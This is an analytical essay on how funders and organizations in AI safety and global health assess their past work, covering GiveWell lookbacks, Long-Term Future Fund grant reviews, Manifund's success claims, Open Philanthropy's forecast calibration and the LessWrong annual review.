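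That reader wanted a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets for the past several years. MIRI has kept its research private by default for years because it fears that publishing could help others build dangerous AI sooner. If it discovered something that made AI systems more capable, the harm from publishing it might outweigh the good from all its other work. The reader accepted that this secrecy might be reasonable when asking large private donors for money, but thought it a poor way to approach the public. For a project too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still report the hours spent, the general type of work, whether the project was continuing and any later effect.

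The employee replied that secrecy was not the main reason for the missing list. MIRI wants to be free to try many unusual things that each have a small chance of success, without justifying every one. The employee said that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less money. The reader answered that other organizations with equally varied projects still tell donors which ones succeeded, which failed and what they cost.

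The reader has the better argument. Danger can justify withholding a result, and in a small field perhaps even the type of research, but it rarely justifies withholding the number of projects or their cost. With those figures, readers could compare MIRI's successes with everything it tried and spent. Wanting flexibility is a reason not to promise donors particular projects in advance, but MIRI could keep that flexibility and still report how many projects it has finished.

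When pressed, the employee named two clear successes, the book and an earlier research team whose ideas had spread widely. The employee also said that when MIRI's staff estimate a project's chance of working out, they seem to be "actually pretty calibrated". Good calibration would be valuable evidence about their judgement, and a simple table of past estimates and outcomes could show it without revealing any research, but the employee didn't provide one. The employee also warned that past projects were a poor guide to future ones because MIRI intends to try things it has never done.

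### A company checks itself against its own rules

Anthropic can compare its conduct with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the tests and safeguards it commits to as its models become more capable. When it announced a revised version in October 2024, it also reported on its first year under the old one. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to provisional tests. In some evaluations, standard techniques might have got slightly better performance out of the models.

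The last of these is the most serious in principle, because a test that understates what a model can do could lead a company to release it without enough protection. Anthropic, which had written the rules and found the breaches itself, concluded that all of them posed minimal risk. It disclosed them while presenting new rules that it said were more flexible, and minor breaches of the old rules helped its case for flexibility. Still, a commitment with a deadline is easy to grade, because a company can't easily describe a late evaluation as a success. FHI, by contrast, could reach almost any verdict on its aim of being humanity's "best effort".

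### Mistakes of the whole movement

In 2024 Euan McLean took a different approach and interviewed 17 AI safety experts about the mistakes the movement had made. He grouped their answers and counted how many people had raised each one. The complaints included these:

| Complaint | People who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on certain theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
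| Promoting views that are too extreme or strange | 4 |
| Not thinking independently enough | 4 |
| Being too close to the leading AI companies | 3 |
| Underestimating public support and policy | 3 |

One reader of the results pointed out that these counts don't show what the other respondents thought of each complaint. Nine people criticized the reliance on theory, but the other eight may have agreed without mentioning it.

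Criticizing a movement is also easier than criticizing one's own employer, and some of the most useful answers were about other people's work. Ajeya Cotra thought some researchers, including those at MIRI, had been too secretive about their results. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a technical researcher, doubted that Wentworth's research programme would help with safety. This is an outside assessment, which Wentworth's own updates can't provide, but it is still a prediction about unfinished research.

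Some respondents thought the movement came across as too extreme, while others found it too conciliatory. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, criticized people in the field for hoping to solve the problem by gaining influence inside AI companies. She also suspected that the field's insularity was deliberate. Three respondents thought the movement had neglected the public and policy for too long, but a reader replied that the early researchers had little political skill and might have made things worse by trying.

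The dispute about theory was partly about what anyone could have known at the time. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, defended MIRI's early approach, saying there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. The same reader thought some experiments had been possible years before researchers tried them. For example, the research group FAR AI later found ways to beat very strong Go-playing programs, and it could have started that work soon after one such program, Leela Zero, was released in 2017.

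## How do funders find out whether past grants worked?

A funder may have hundreds of past grants to review, while an organization reviewing its own work usually has only a few projects. If the funder wrote down what it expected from each grant, it can later check how often it was right. Elie Hassenfeld, who now runs GiveWell, said in its webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) that, as far as he knew, grantmakers extremely rarely compared expected and actual results systematically. GiveWell had long reviewed the charities it recommended, but it didn't formally evaluate its own past grants until it published its first lookbacks in 2025.

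### How a lookback works

Before GiveWell makes a grant, its staff build a model of how much good the money should do. They estimate, for example, what it costs to reach one child, how many of the children would have gone without help otherwise, and how much the treatment lowers a child's risk of dying. A few years later they return to the model:

1. They collect the grantee's data on spending, people reached and quality, and interview the grantee and sometimes local officials.
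2. They look for newer research on the assumptions that the grantee doesn't control, such as how common a disease is.
3. They put the new figures into the model and compare the result with the original estimate.
4. They decide whether they would make the grant again, knowing what they know now, and what to change in similar grants.

A GiveWell lookback usually compares two estimates, since nobody can observe a death that a vaccine prevented. It therefore mostly shows how much GiveWell's best guess has changed.

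GiveWell chose its first two cases because enough time had passed, the grants were large or otherwise important, and the findings could inform upcoming decisions. It revised its guesses about the two in opposite directions.

New Incentives gives caregivers in northern Nigeria small cash payments when they bring children to be vaccinated. GiveWell expected its first $17 million to prevent 4,300 deaths and now estimates 7,900, mainly because enrolling a child cost about $20 instead of $40. GiveWell attributes the saving to economies of scale, the charity's own efforts to cut costs, and a fall in the value of the Nigerian currency, which meant each donated dollar paid for more. It hadn't worked out how much each contributed. That breakdown would help in judging GiveWell's foresight, because savings from the devaluation aren't evidence that GiveWell is good at spotting charities that will grow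 efficiently.

GiveWell also had little new evidence that the payments work. In the first version of its full review, *Lookback* (2025), GiveWell still relied on a randomized trial run in three states from 2017 to 2020, and it had no data from similar areas without the programme.

Helen Keller Intl supports government campaigns that give young children vitamin A. GiveWell cut its estimate of the deaths prevented by the first two years of a $7.5 million grant in Nigeria from 2,200 to 450. The campaigns went roughly to plan, delivering about 11 million supplements to about 2.5 million children, but GiveWell revised two of its assumptions. After a newer survey, it lowered its estimate of vitamin A deficiency in Nigeria from 25% to 14%. It had also guessed that only 5% of children would get supplements without the charity's help, and now thinks the share was about 45%. GiveWell says it would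 probably have made a smaller grant if it had known this. By its later estimates, the campaigns were cost-effective enough to fund in only two of the five states the grant covered.

A funder that checked only whether Helen Keller Intl had delivered the supplements would have called the grant a success and missed that the estimated benefit had fallen by about 80%.

### A review that needed its own review

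GiveWell announced these findings on 9 July 2025. On 21 July it found an error in the New Incentives figures, and it posted a warning while it was still working out the cause. The first version estimated that the roughly $120 million GiveWell had committed to New Incentives up to 2026 would prevent about 27,000 deaths. GiveWell had miscalculated the cost of preventing each death, and the corrected estimate was about 45,000 deaths. GiveWell also decided that the comparison was misleading because it included money New Incentives hadn't spent and infants it hadn't enrolled, so the corrected version covers only the first $17 million.

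The main conclusion held, because New Incentives still did much better than expected. But the review was meant to show how far off an earlier number had been, and its own headline number rose by two thirds.

Before the correction, a reader named Nick had tested the 27,000 figure. In *Sanity check*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he spent 90 minutes on rough calculations and concluded that the figure was about twice what was plausible. He had mistaken the number of children enrolled in 2023, 1.5 million, for the total across all years. A GiveWell researcher replied that the money would enrol about 6.3 million children, which by Nick's method allowed for up to 60,000 deaths prevented. Nick accepted this, and GiveWell reworded the sentence that had misled him. He could check the figure only because GiveWell publishes its inputs. But he suspected an overestimate when the real error had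 made the figure too low, so a quick outside check can't replace going through the spreadsheet.

### Later lookbacks and better evidence

In June 2026 GiveWell staff presented four lookbacks, including the one on New Incentives. With Helen Keller Intl, that makes five cases to compare:

| Grant | Result compared with expectations | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, Nigeria, $17 million | About twice as cost-effective | The charity's data on costs and enrolment |
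| Helen Keller Intl, Nigeria, $7.5 million | Much less cost-effective | New surveys of deficiency and coverage |
| Chlorine dispensers, East Africa and Malawi, about $65 million | About a third as many users | An independent survey |
| Mosquito nets, Democratic Republic of the Congo | About the same | Child deaths before and after campaigns; interviews |
| Pneumonia treatment, Tanzania, $13 million | About the same, with less confidence | Stocks of the drug compared with other medicines |

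GiveWell's grant for chlorine dispensers shows the risk of relying on a grantee's own data. The charity Evidence Action installs the dispensers near wells and other water sources so that people can treat their drinking water. GiveWell's *Lookback*, an earlier review of the same grant, reported that Evidence Action had met its installation targets, and GiveWell revised the estimated impact only "somewhat downwards". Then a separate study in Kenya suggested that far fewer people were using the chlorine than Evidence Action's monitoring showed. GiveWell paid for an independent survey in Uganda and Malawi, which put the number of users at roughly 2 million instead of 5 million, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*.

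GiveWell thinks five or six problems together caused the gap. One was that Evidence Action's staff measured chlorine by matching a water sample to a colour wheel, which leaves room for a hopeful reading. Staff also seem to have departed from the rules for choosing which households to visit. Evidence Action's *Following the Evidence, Even When It's Hard* accepts the finding and says that 70% fewer people had detectable chlorine in their water than the charity had believed. GiveWell didn't renew the grant. It still thinks the original decision was right given what it knew in 2022, but wishes it had paid for independent checks sooner.

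The evidence on mosquito nets is much stronger, and it comes from actual deaths rather than only an updated model. Campaigns reached different Congolese provinces at different times, so GiveWell could compare children born just before a campaign in their province with children born just after. It estimated that the campaigns cut the risk of child death by about 25%, close to what it had predicted. The survey data had been available for years, but GiveWell hadn't had enough staff to analyse them. AI coding tools made the work easier.

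Of the five, the Tanzanian grants most resemble AI safety grants. The organization Results for Development advised the government on how to keep a pneumonia drug in stock, and the share of health facilities that had it rose from about 48% to 90%. But the government had asked for the help because it already wanted to keep the drug in stock. To estimate what would have happened anyway, GiveWell looked at medicines the advisers hadn't worked on. Stocks of those rose too, but more slowly. Many AI safety grants also pay people to advise or influence institutions that might have acted without them, and a funder could look for similar comparisons.

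Adam Salisbury, who led that lookback, also tries to separate surprises that GiveWell could have foreseen from those it couldn't, which helps readers judge GiveWell's decisions as well as their results. He doesn't blame GiveWell for not foreseeing that COVID would delay the work in Tanzania, but he thinks it should have foreseen that a presidential election would delay a malaria vaccine programme in Kenya.

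### An outside review of 23 grants

The Long-Term Future Fund paid for small, speculative projects meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects, many of them in AI safety. EA Funds, which ran it, announced in 2026 that the fund was closing after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million.

In 2021 Nuño Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to find out what had become of the fund's grants from two early rounds. He searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee and judged the results against what the fund had hoped for. He deliberately kept this quick and mostly didn't contact the people involved. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. The other 23 came out like this:

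| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of "30 to 40%". He found it disappointing at first, though he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. His table mostly supports higher figures:

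| What to count | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All grants | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| All money | $325,750 of $803,650 | 41% |
| Only grants with enough information | 11 of 17 | 65% |

The first two rates count the six grants with very little information as failures. The third leaves them out, which amounts to assuming they did about as well as the rest. If all six had succeeded, the rate would be 17 of 23, or 74%. Only the share of money comes close to Sempere's own range, and he doesn't explain how he arrived at that range.

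The missing information matters a great deal because those six grants accounted for more than a third of the money. Sempere first assumed that projects with no trace online had failed. When he followed up on some, he learned that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere's two public examples show what the grades mean. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere graded this grant as more successful than expected, but added that what mattered was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which he couldn't measure. The fund also gave $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow. Sempere graded that grant as successful as expected, relying largely on the organizer's account because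 the centre's website was in Russian.

Sempere gave some of the fund's managers a version with a verdict on every grant, and some of them found it useful. He didn't publish it because he worried that grantees would find public verdicts unfair or stressful and that other people might treat them worse. He thought most grantees had taken a reasonable risk, even if it failed. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistake could do one person a lot of harm. These are good reasons, especially because many grantees are individuals. But without that version, readers can't check 21 of the 23 grades.

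### Checking when grantees come back

Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done a review like his. One of the fund's early managers had explained that the team didn't have time for proper follow-ups and planned instead to look closely at a past grant when the same person applied again. The manager expected many grantees to reapply, and thought that having a real decision to make would improve the review.

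Reviewing past grants when grantees reapply is an efficient way to decide whether to fund someone twice, but it leaves out everyone who doesn't reapply. Some of them will have failed and left the field. Others finished a one-off project, or did so well that a larger funder or an AI company took over paying them. Since both the worst and the best results can go missing, the remaining cases could make the fund look better or worse than it was.

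In July 2022, a fund granted $100,000 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. *Review of past grants*, a forum post from almost two years later, reported no sign of the game. The fund manager who had been the main evaluator replied that the lack of output made the grant "bad in-retrospect", but that this was the normal result for early-stage projects. The manager also told donors who wanted analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's not to give to the fund. According to another reply, grantees send in progress reports every six months, so the fund had information about results that it didn't publish. The fund had also commissioned some evaluation work but was unhappy with it.

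Even a finished game would have been hard to evaluate. People in the same discussion disagreed about the value of an earlier game, in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. More than 450,000 people played it in its first 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it and saw almost no lasting effect. The evaluator knew several people who had learned about safety ideas from it and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000.

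The fund did publish most of the data needed to count its grants, which is the denominator for any success rate. A payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues covers 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023, and 52 grantees asked not to appear publicly. The report lists where the money went but doesn't cover the results. EA Funds has promised that the fund's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, will publish quarterly reports with some assessment of impact and include private grants in the totals. The first is due by the end of 2026.

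### Arguing from the best cases

Manifund, a charity that gives individuals budgets to hand out as grants, instead points to individual successes. Manifund (2026) wrote in a fundraising appeal for its AI safety programme that because its giving depends on rare big wins, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". Its examples include $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, who later founded a research group on AI welfare, and $335,000 for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming. Manifund admits that the Apollo grant is less impressive because other funders had already put in $2 million.

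The main example is Timaeus, a research group that received $143,000 from Manifund in August 2023. Timaeus later merged into a new organization, Resolution, which got $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early donors as if they had been investors:

- Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023.
- Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million.
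- $32 million is about 53 times $599,700.
- Manifund's $143,000 would therefore have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on the whole regranting programme.

If one grant did enough good to justify the whole budget, and none of the others did harm, then the programme was worth its cost even if every other grant failed. But this depends on how much that grant was worth, and the calculation is fragile. Manifund considers a 20% share conservative, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. If the right share is below about 14%, the grant no longer covers the budget. Real investors' stakes also shrink each time a company sells new shares. If funders had taken a 20% stake in each year from 2023 to 2026, the return would be about 27 times, and Manifund's grant would be worth $3.9 million.

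A bigger problem is that the $160 million is for future work. It shows that Coefficient Giving thinks highly of the team, which is some evidence of quality, but it is still a prediction, like the first funder's. Timaeus might also have survived without Manifund. Another funder gave it $455,000 later the same autumn, and its founder says the early money let the group start months sooner. That head start may be valuable, but it is worth much less than a whole organization.

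Manifund links to a list of all its grants, so someone else could grade the failures too. It asked an AI system to go through the grants, but only to rank the best ones.

### What the largest funder reports

Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety, security and training people for the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The funder is also making decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and one $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation. Speed may be the right choice if powerful AI is close, but checking results afterwards is more important when fewer people examine each grant beforehand.

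Coefficient Giving reports those results mostly through examples. The 2026 update describes the good work of a few grantees and treats the amount of money going out as a sign that there are many promising opportunities. In March, the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, admitted that for years he had "struggled to crisply articulate our track record". The AI entry in his list of wins says that the funder "jumpstarted the field" but gives no measure of the results.

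Coefficient Giving made its first grant to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, in 2019. The grant was $250,000. MATS was then a side project run by students, and its first group had five fellows. It now takes about 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That is a real, measurable result, but MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, and people that strong might well have found safety jobs anyway. Following the applicants it narrowly rejected would help show how much difference the programme makes.

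A search for a systematic review of AI safety grants published in 2025 or 2026 found none, although funders may have done some privately. The closest match is *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, which reports grantees' news project by project. It covers a small grants programme, run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, that funds many causes. One team had a grant to improve the statistics of clinical trials but switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out, and some of its members went on to work with Anthropic on interpretability. The team stopped its original project early, but a funder looking for talented people might still count the grant among the best.

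### Testing the case for risky bets

All of these AI safety funders can reply that they expect many grants to fail. Under "hits-based giving", a funder backs many long shots and expects a few enormous successes to make up for the rest. EA Funds tells donors to its new fund that most grants will achieve little or nothing. On this view, Sempere's success rate is almost no evidence of whether the fund did well, because that depends on how good the best grants were.

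The argument is sound up to a point, and venture capital works in much the same way. But a funder with poor judgement would also have many failures and could make the same argument. One commenter on the video game grant wrote that the approach only makes sense if "you actually hit every now and then".

A small sample of grants can't settle whether a funder's strategy is working. If one grant in 50 is a big success, a reviewer who looks at 23 grants has a 63% chance of finding none, even if the strategy is working perfectly. At that rate, the Long-Term Future Fund's 820 grants should include about 16 big successes, which is enough to make looking for them worthwhile.

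Before making each grant, the fund would have had to record whether the grant was a long shot and what would count as a big success. Otherwise it could call any failure a long shot afterwards. Someone outside the fund would then grade every grant after a fixed number of years, including the private ones, and look for harm as well as benefit. The grader would also need a comparison group, such as applicants the fund narrowly rejected. The fund accepted 37% of applications in 2022 and early 2023, which implies that it turned down roughly 550. If the people it narrowly rejected went on to do equally valuable work, its choices or its money made little difference.

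The same commenter suggested spending 2% of grant money on outside evaluation. That would have been about $700,000 over the Long-Term Future Fund's history. It would be about $20 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

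## How accurate are funders' forecasts about their own grants?

As an experiment, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began recording forecasts about its grants in early 2016. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, the aim was to make explicit the predictions already implicit in its grant decisions, so that staff could check them for accuracy.

### How staff record a forecast

At Open Philanthropy, the staff member investigating a possible grant writes an internal document with the case for it and any doubts. The document has an optional table for predictions, where the investigator enters each event, its probability, and a date by which it should happen. Two more columns stay blank until later, one for a score of "true", "false" or "not assessed" and one for comments. Open Philanthropy suggested that staff scan their write-ups for expectations or worries they could turn into predictions.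 According to Prieto, write-ups had between three and eight predictions each, or about one for every $1 million granted.

Once the funder approved a grant, the predictions about it went into a database. If the grant came up for renewal, the investigator scored the old predictions while finding out how the first grant had gone. Otherwise, the funder asked the investigator to score them after they came due. The database produced a calibration chart for each investigator and each cause-area team.

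Muehlhauser listed reasons for recording numerical forecasts in an internal document that Prieto quotes. "Seems likely" could mean 55% or 90%, and people easily forget what they expected of a grantee. A funder may never learn whether its grant caused a success, but it can check whether the events it predicted happened about as often as it said they would.

### What the forecasts are about

The example in Prieto (2022), *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a set of workshop slides, concerns the Global Priorities Institute, a research institute at Oxford. It has three predictions, all due by July 2022:

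- an 80% chance that the institute would hire at least two postdoctoral researchers
- a 60% chance that it would publish at least three peer-reviewed papers on population ethics
- a 40% chance that it would run a workshop on forecasting existential risks

Prieto marked the third forecast true because he was speaking at that workshop. All three are easy to grade, but they measure activity. The number of papers comes closest to the institute's purpose, but it would be the same whether or not anyone learned something important from them.

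A prediction about a farm animal grant was closer to the grant's real purpose. The investigator expected the grantee to play a lead role in securing more than 20 new global commitments to cage-free eggs by the end of 2019, which would improve the lives of over 20 million hens if companies carried them out. This prediction is harder to grade, because someone has to decide what counts as a lead role.

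Open Philanthropy (2016) published a forecast about its grant of about $5.6 million over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. It hoped the centre would help establish AI safety as a research field and make it easier for researchers to enter. It forecast a 50% chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider its reputation reasonably good. Reputation has some bearing on the grant's purpose, but spending has much less, since the grant itself supplied about $1.1 million a year, more than half the threshold. Both conditions could have been met without any more researchers taking up the subject. The grant page does not report whether the forecast came true.

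### The 2022 results

By 16 March 2022, Open Philanthropy staff had made 2,850 predictions across all the causes it funded. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had scored 743 as true or false. Prieto reports a mean Brier score of 0.217, where lower is better. Assigning 50% to every prediction would have scored 0.25, which is a fair baseline because 382 came true and 361 did not.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share |
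|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

A forecast on the border belongs to the lower row, so an 80% forecast counts under 70–80%.

Prieto's slides split the score into the three parts introduced earlier, calibration error, resolution and the uncertainty of the events themselves:

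0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

The last term depends only on the share of predictions that came true. That share was 51%, so the term is almost at its maximum.

The calibration error of 0.004 is small. Its square root is about 0.06, so the stated probabilities typically differed by about six percentage points from how often the events happened. Removing that error would only have improved the score from 0.217 to 0.213.

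The forecasts did better than a constant 50% because of their resolution, which was 0.037. The rows of the table contributed very unequally to it. In the 0–10% row, the share of forecasts that came true is 40 points from the overall 51%, a squared gap of 0.16. In the 40–50% row, which has more than three times as many forecasts, the gap is under six points and its square is about 0.003. A forecaster who always knew what would happen would have a resolution of 0.25, so Open Philanthropy's staff achieved about 15% of that maximum.

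The accuracy of individual forecasts varied a lot. The median squared gap was 0.16, so half of the forecasts gave at least a 60% chance to what happened. About a quarter did worse than a forecast of 50% would have.

For comparison, Prieto cites a score of 0.21 for first-year participants without training in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, averaged 0.150. Neither comparison is very informative, because the questions were different and those forecasters could update their answers, whereas grant investigators made each forecast only once.

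### What low resolution means for choosing between grants

Suppose an investigator gives one grantee a 60% chance of reaching its main milestone and another grantee 80%. Events in the row that includes 60% happened 64% of the time, and those in the row that includes 80% happened 69% of the time. With only about 100 forecasts in each row, the true difference could be zero or nearly as large as the 20 percentage points the investigator stated. On this evidence, a funder shouldn't put much weight on such a gap.

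Larger gaps between forecasts were much more reliable. Of the events that staff gave a 20% chance or less, 17% happened, compared with 80% of those they gave more than an 80% chance. But these two groups make up only 18% of the scored forecasts.

Good calibration is still useful, because a funder with 100 milestones coming up can estimate how many its grantees will miss and budget for that, even if it can't tell which ones. Prieto thinks this may be enough, since better resolution would take more of the investigators' time. Most of these forecasts took them seconds or minutes. Muehlhauser guessed that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but that they need to gather information about each case to achieve good resolution.

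The choice of questions may also explain some of the low resolution. An investigator who makes forecasts only about very uncertain outcomes will put many of them near 50%, which is not a sign of poor judgement.

The database leaves out the applicants the funder turned down, which is a bigger limitation for anyone judging a grantmaker. A grantmaker could be excellent at predicting which funded groups will hire on time and still be bad at deciding which groups to fund.

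The system was partly meant to make staff more accurate forecasters, but Prieto's slides show no apparent improvement over time.

### Near-certain and long-range forecasts

Staff gave a probability above 90% to only eight of the scored events, and three of those didn't happen. The sample is very small, but someone whose 95% forecasts were well calibrated would miss three or more out of eight less than 1% of the time. By Prieto's method for error bars, the true success rate for forecasts above 90% is probably between 34% and 83%. He advises the typical forecaster at Open Philanthropy to lower any forecast that feels almost certain, but says individuals differed a great deal and should check their own charts. The three misses could also share a cause, such as one overconfident investigator. Forecasts between 80% and 90% were well calibrated, so the problem may be confined to a few cases.

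Surprisingly, forecasts about the more distant future were about as accurate as those about the near future. Prieto doubts this means the distant future is no harder to predict, though that would be encouraging for AI safety. Staff chose their own questions, and they may have written long-range forecasts only where they thought the answer was fairly predictable. He notes that longer-range forecasts were less accurate in the Good Judgment Project, where the organizers set the questions, but more accurate on the site PredictionBook, where users choose their own.

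Some forecasts also depend more on a sequence of steps than on how much time passes. For example, predicting whether a research project will produce a certain finding may be equally hard if the project takes two years or four. About half of the predictions had horizons of two years or less, and only 13% had horizons of four years or more, so they can't show how reliable forecasts of ten years or longer are.

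### Who scored the forecasts, and which ones they left out

Staff who grade their own predictions may read the results generously. Prieto points out that they could also have chosen events that were easy to predict, perhaps without realizing it. Many investigators scored a grant's predictions while considering whether to renew it, and someone who already favours renewal has a reason to see the first grant as a success.

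Outside scorers would avoid some of this, but Prieto's slides note that much of the information is confidential, that outsiders would need a lot of background from the same busy investigators, and that a demanding outsider could damage the funder's relationship with a grantee.

The missing scores are at least as serious a problem. Of the 1,345 predictions that had come due, staff hadn't scored 487, mostly because the grants were still active and might be renewed. They had marked another 115 "not assessed". Some of those were too vague or too much work to grade, and others depended on a condition that was never met or a grant that never went ahead. Prieto had no figures for how common each reason was. A further 57 predictions had no end date, so they could come true but never fail.

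He warns against treating the missing scores as a random sample. For example, projects that fall behind may keep their grants open longer, which would make missed deadlines more common among the unscored predictions. If the 487 overdue forecasts had an average score of 0.30, the average for all forecasts with a known or knowable outcome would be 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. An average of 0.30 would be poor but not absurd, since saying 70% about events that happen half the time scores 0.29. There is no evidence that the missing forecasts were that bad, but the calculation shows how much the headline result depends on them.

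Prieto also calls the whole analysis exploratory, because he formed his hypotheses after looking at the data. That affects his explanations more than the counts, which anyone can recalculate from the published table.

### GiveWell's forecasts

GiveWell has published its forecasts on its grant pages since 2021, so outsiders can see each one before the outcome is known. Open Philanthropy kept most of its forecasts internal but published a few, such as the one about the Berkeley centre.

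In 2023 GiveWell gathered its forecasts into a database. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had resolved. The pattern was similar to Open Philanthropy's. Events GiveWell considered unlikely happened slightly more often than it predicted, and likely ones slightly less often. For example, forecasts in the 10–20% group averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened. GiveWell calls its overall score "reasonable" but doesn't give a Brier score or the counts needed to calculate one.

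GiveWell says some forecasts hadn't resolved on time because they were about the results of its own planned analyses, which it hadn't done. When it funded Evidence Action's chlorine dispensers in January 2022, it gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would estimate the programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By April 2023, it didn't have enough new data to update its estimate. It said it could still check the prediction once it finished the update.

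This example shows a weakness in forecasts about one's own future estimates. If GiveWell had updated on time, it would probably have relied on Evidence Action's monitoring, and could have marked the forecast true using figures that the independent survey later contradicted. The delay also kept the forecast out of the 198 settled forecasts, and forecasts about troubled programmes may be left out this way more often than others. GiveWell doesn't say how many forecasts were late, or how many of the 462 unsettled ones had come due.

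GiveWell's main lesson was that its staff and the organizations it funds are often too optimistic about how long things will take. This is more useful to a grantmaker than an overall score because it suggests a specific correction. GiveWell also started posting some of its questions on Metaculus to bring in forecasters with no stake in the grant, and offered $2,250 in prizes for insightful comments.

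### Newer results and AI grants

GiveWell planned to repeat its analysis at the end of each year, starting in 2024. On its policy page *Internal forecasts* (2017, updated October 2024), it promises only occasional public updates. Web searches found no overall result from GiveWell after November 2024. Its lookbacks since then give much more detail, but they cover only a handful of grants.

No newer score from Coefficient Giving turned up either, although it still makes forecasts. In August 2023 it hired someone to lead both its grants for forecasting and its internal forecasting. It closed its separate forecasting fund in March 2026, but says its grantmakers still often make predictions about grants. The latest public score is therefore more than four years old, from a time when the funder was giving far less to AI safety.

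The searches also found no breakdown for AI grants from any period. This gap matters because accuracy differed between causes. Prieto reports that three quarters of Open Philanthropy's focus areas scored better than 0.25, the score they would have got by always saying 50%. He doesn't say which ones, so AI could be among them or among the quarter or so that did no better. The database was already producing a separate chart for each cause's team in 2022, so Open Philanthropy could probably publish the AI team's chart without naming grantees.

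## What does the LessWrong annual review measure?

Much of the thinking behind AI safety strategy is harder to score than a forecast with a date and a clear outcome. On LessWrong, people write posts that propose a concept, criticize a line of research or argue about how the field should organize itself. Readers vote on a post when it first appears, and a new idea can seem better than it is. The annual review lets them vote again a year or more later. LessWrong describes it as "kind of like our site's peer review process".

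### What the organizers wanted

Raemon, one of the people who run the forum, announced the first review in November 2019 in *The LessWrong 2018 Review*. It had three aims:

- to give authors better long-term rewards and feedback
- to choose the best posts for a book and an online collection
- to establish what the community thought about controversial posts

Raemon thought everyday votes and comments encouraged clickbait and controversy, while a rigorous post might get few comments because readers found little in it to criticize. Vote totals were also hard to interpret, since some posts scored highly because readers agreed they were true and others because they contained an exciting hypothesis. Raemon wanted the final vote to show which posts seemed useful in retrospect and which seemed "epistemically sound" (roughly, well reasoned and likely to be right).

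The vote doesn't separate a post's influence from its correctness, though a strategist would want to know both. The launch post described a planned single rating from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant the voter would be happy to see the post in the collection. On the current scale, a vote of 1 means a post was good, 4 that it was quite important and 9 that it was "a crucial piece of intellectual progress". Someone who thinks a post was both influential and wrong has to combine those opinions in one number.

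LessWrong printed book collections for the posts of 2018, 2019 and 2020, then stopped. Oliver Habryka, another organizer, explained in *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023) that each collection had taken four to five months of staff time and that the books had lost money overall. The winners now appear on a "Best of LessWrong" page and at the top of the site.

### From nomination to final vote

The review takes about two months and has three phases:

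| Phase | Length | What users do | What a post needs to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | 2 weeks | Cast preliminary votes | Two positive votes |
| Discussion | 4 weeks | Write reviews and argue about them | At least one review |
| Final vote | 2 weeks | Vote again after skimming the reviews | A place in roughly the top 50 |

Anyone can write a review, and the organizers encourage authors to review their own posts. The organizers treat the final ranking as strong guidance but keep some right to overrule it.

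Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, a vote of 4 costs 10 and a vote of 9 costs 45. The general formula is n(n + 1)/2 for a vote of strength n, so each extra step costs one point more than the step before. Here are three ways to spend the whole budget:

| Ballot | Cost | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven 9s and five 1s | 495 + 5 = 500 | 104 |
| Fifty 4s | 500 | 200 |
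| Five 9s, twenty 4s and seventy-five 1s | 225 + 200 + 75 = 500 | 200 |

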